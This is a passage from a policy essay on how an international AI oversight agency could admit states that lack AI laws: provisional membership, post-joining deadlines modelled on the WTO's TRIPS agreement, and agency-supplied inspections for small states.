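A provisional member could attend meetings, get help with drafting and receive warnings about incidents. It would have no vote on standards and could not be certified until it had a law. Norway, for instance, could take part from the first day and become a full member once the EU AI Act applied there.

Provisional membership can last for decades. Tunisia joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), provisionally in 1959 and became a full member in 1990. A government that already gets most of what it wants as a provisional member has little reason to go through a difficult vote in parliament. Provisional membership would therefore need to expire, perhaps after four years, with one extension at most.

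A harder problem is that every African country that joined would start as a provisional member without a vote, because none passes the statute test on present scores. EU members would hold most of the votes. African governments can already join WAICO as founding members, and 13 have. The agency could reduce the imbalance by letting provisional members vote on the budget, the choice of director and help for poorer countries, and reserving only votes on technical standards for full members.

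### A deadline after joining

If the law can come after joining, a state becomes a full member at once and has a fixed time to pass it. The WTO did this with its agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. Members had one year to comply after the agreement took effect on 1 January 1995, according to AMPEID, a database of health policy. Developing countries got five years and the poorest got 11.

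When India failed to set up a required system for receiving patent applications, the United States brought a complaint and won it in 1997, and India amended its law in 1999. For the poorest countries, though, members have extended the main deadline three times, and it now runs to 2034. Deadlines worked where another member had a commercial reason to complain and a tribunal could rule on the complaint, but were extended where almost nobody wanted to insist on them.

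Few governments would have a commercial reason to complain that Togo had no law on frontier models, so the agency would do better to make the penalty automatic. A member that missed its deadline would lose its vote on standards unless the other members voted to give it more time. The strong version of the IAIO plan also relies on punishment by default.

The deadline for passing a law should reflect how long these laws take. Japan's took about 14 months from the first meeting of its expert panel to entry into force, but it has no penalties. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force, and its duties on general-purpose models applied a year after that. Brazil's bill dates from 2023 and would already have missed a three-year deadline. Four years from joining, or from the publication of the agency's standards if that came later,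 looks tight but possible for most parliaments.

The law's duties should also be in force by the deadline, not just approved by parliament. Otherwise a government could pass an act in the final month and postpone its rules for years. The agency would have to define in advance what counts, for instance that by the deadline frontier developers must be legally required to assess risk and face a fine if they don't.

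This is the best of the three arrangements for countries such as the UK and Canada, which have capable officials and lack only a statute. It would be less useful to a country that could pass a law in time but had nobody to enforce it.

### Monitoring supplied by the agency

The agency could do the technical work for those countries, as the IAIO plan allows. Its staff would test models or visit data centres and pass their findings to the national government. Small states already share regulators in other fields. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority oversees aviation for six island states, including Dominica, none of which could easily staff a full authority of its own.

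The country would still need a law to authorise penalties and to give the agency's inspectors the right to enter a data centre and demand its records. But the law could be short. It could adopt the agency's standards by reference, name the inspectors as authorised officers, and let a minister or court impose penalties based on their reports. Lesotho's parliament could debate such an act in a few sittings.

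This arrangement would suit few of the countries that build frontier models, because they are unlikely to want international staff in their laboratories. The countries it would help most may have little to inspect at first, apart from chatbots built abroad and perhaps one large data centre. The cost should therefore be modest, and the agency would be ready if a developer moved its training to one of these countries to avoid stricter rules.

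An agency that monitored companies on Lesotho's behalf would have a conflict of interest in certifying Lesotho's regulatory system, because it would be assessing its own work. Inspectors from another member's regulator would have to carry out the assessment instead.
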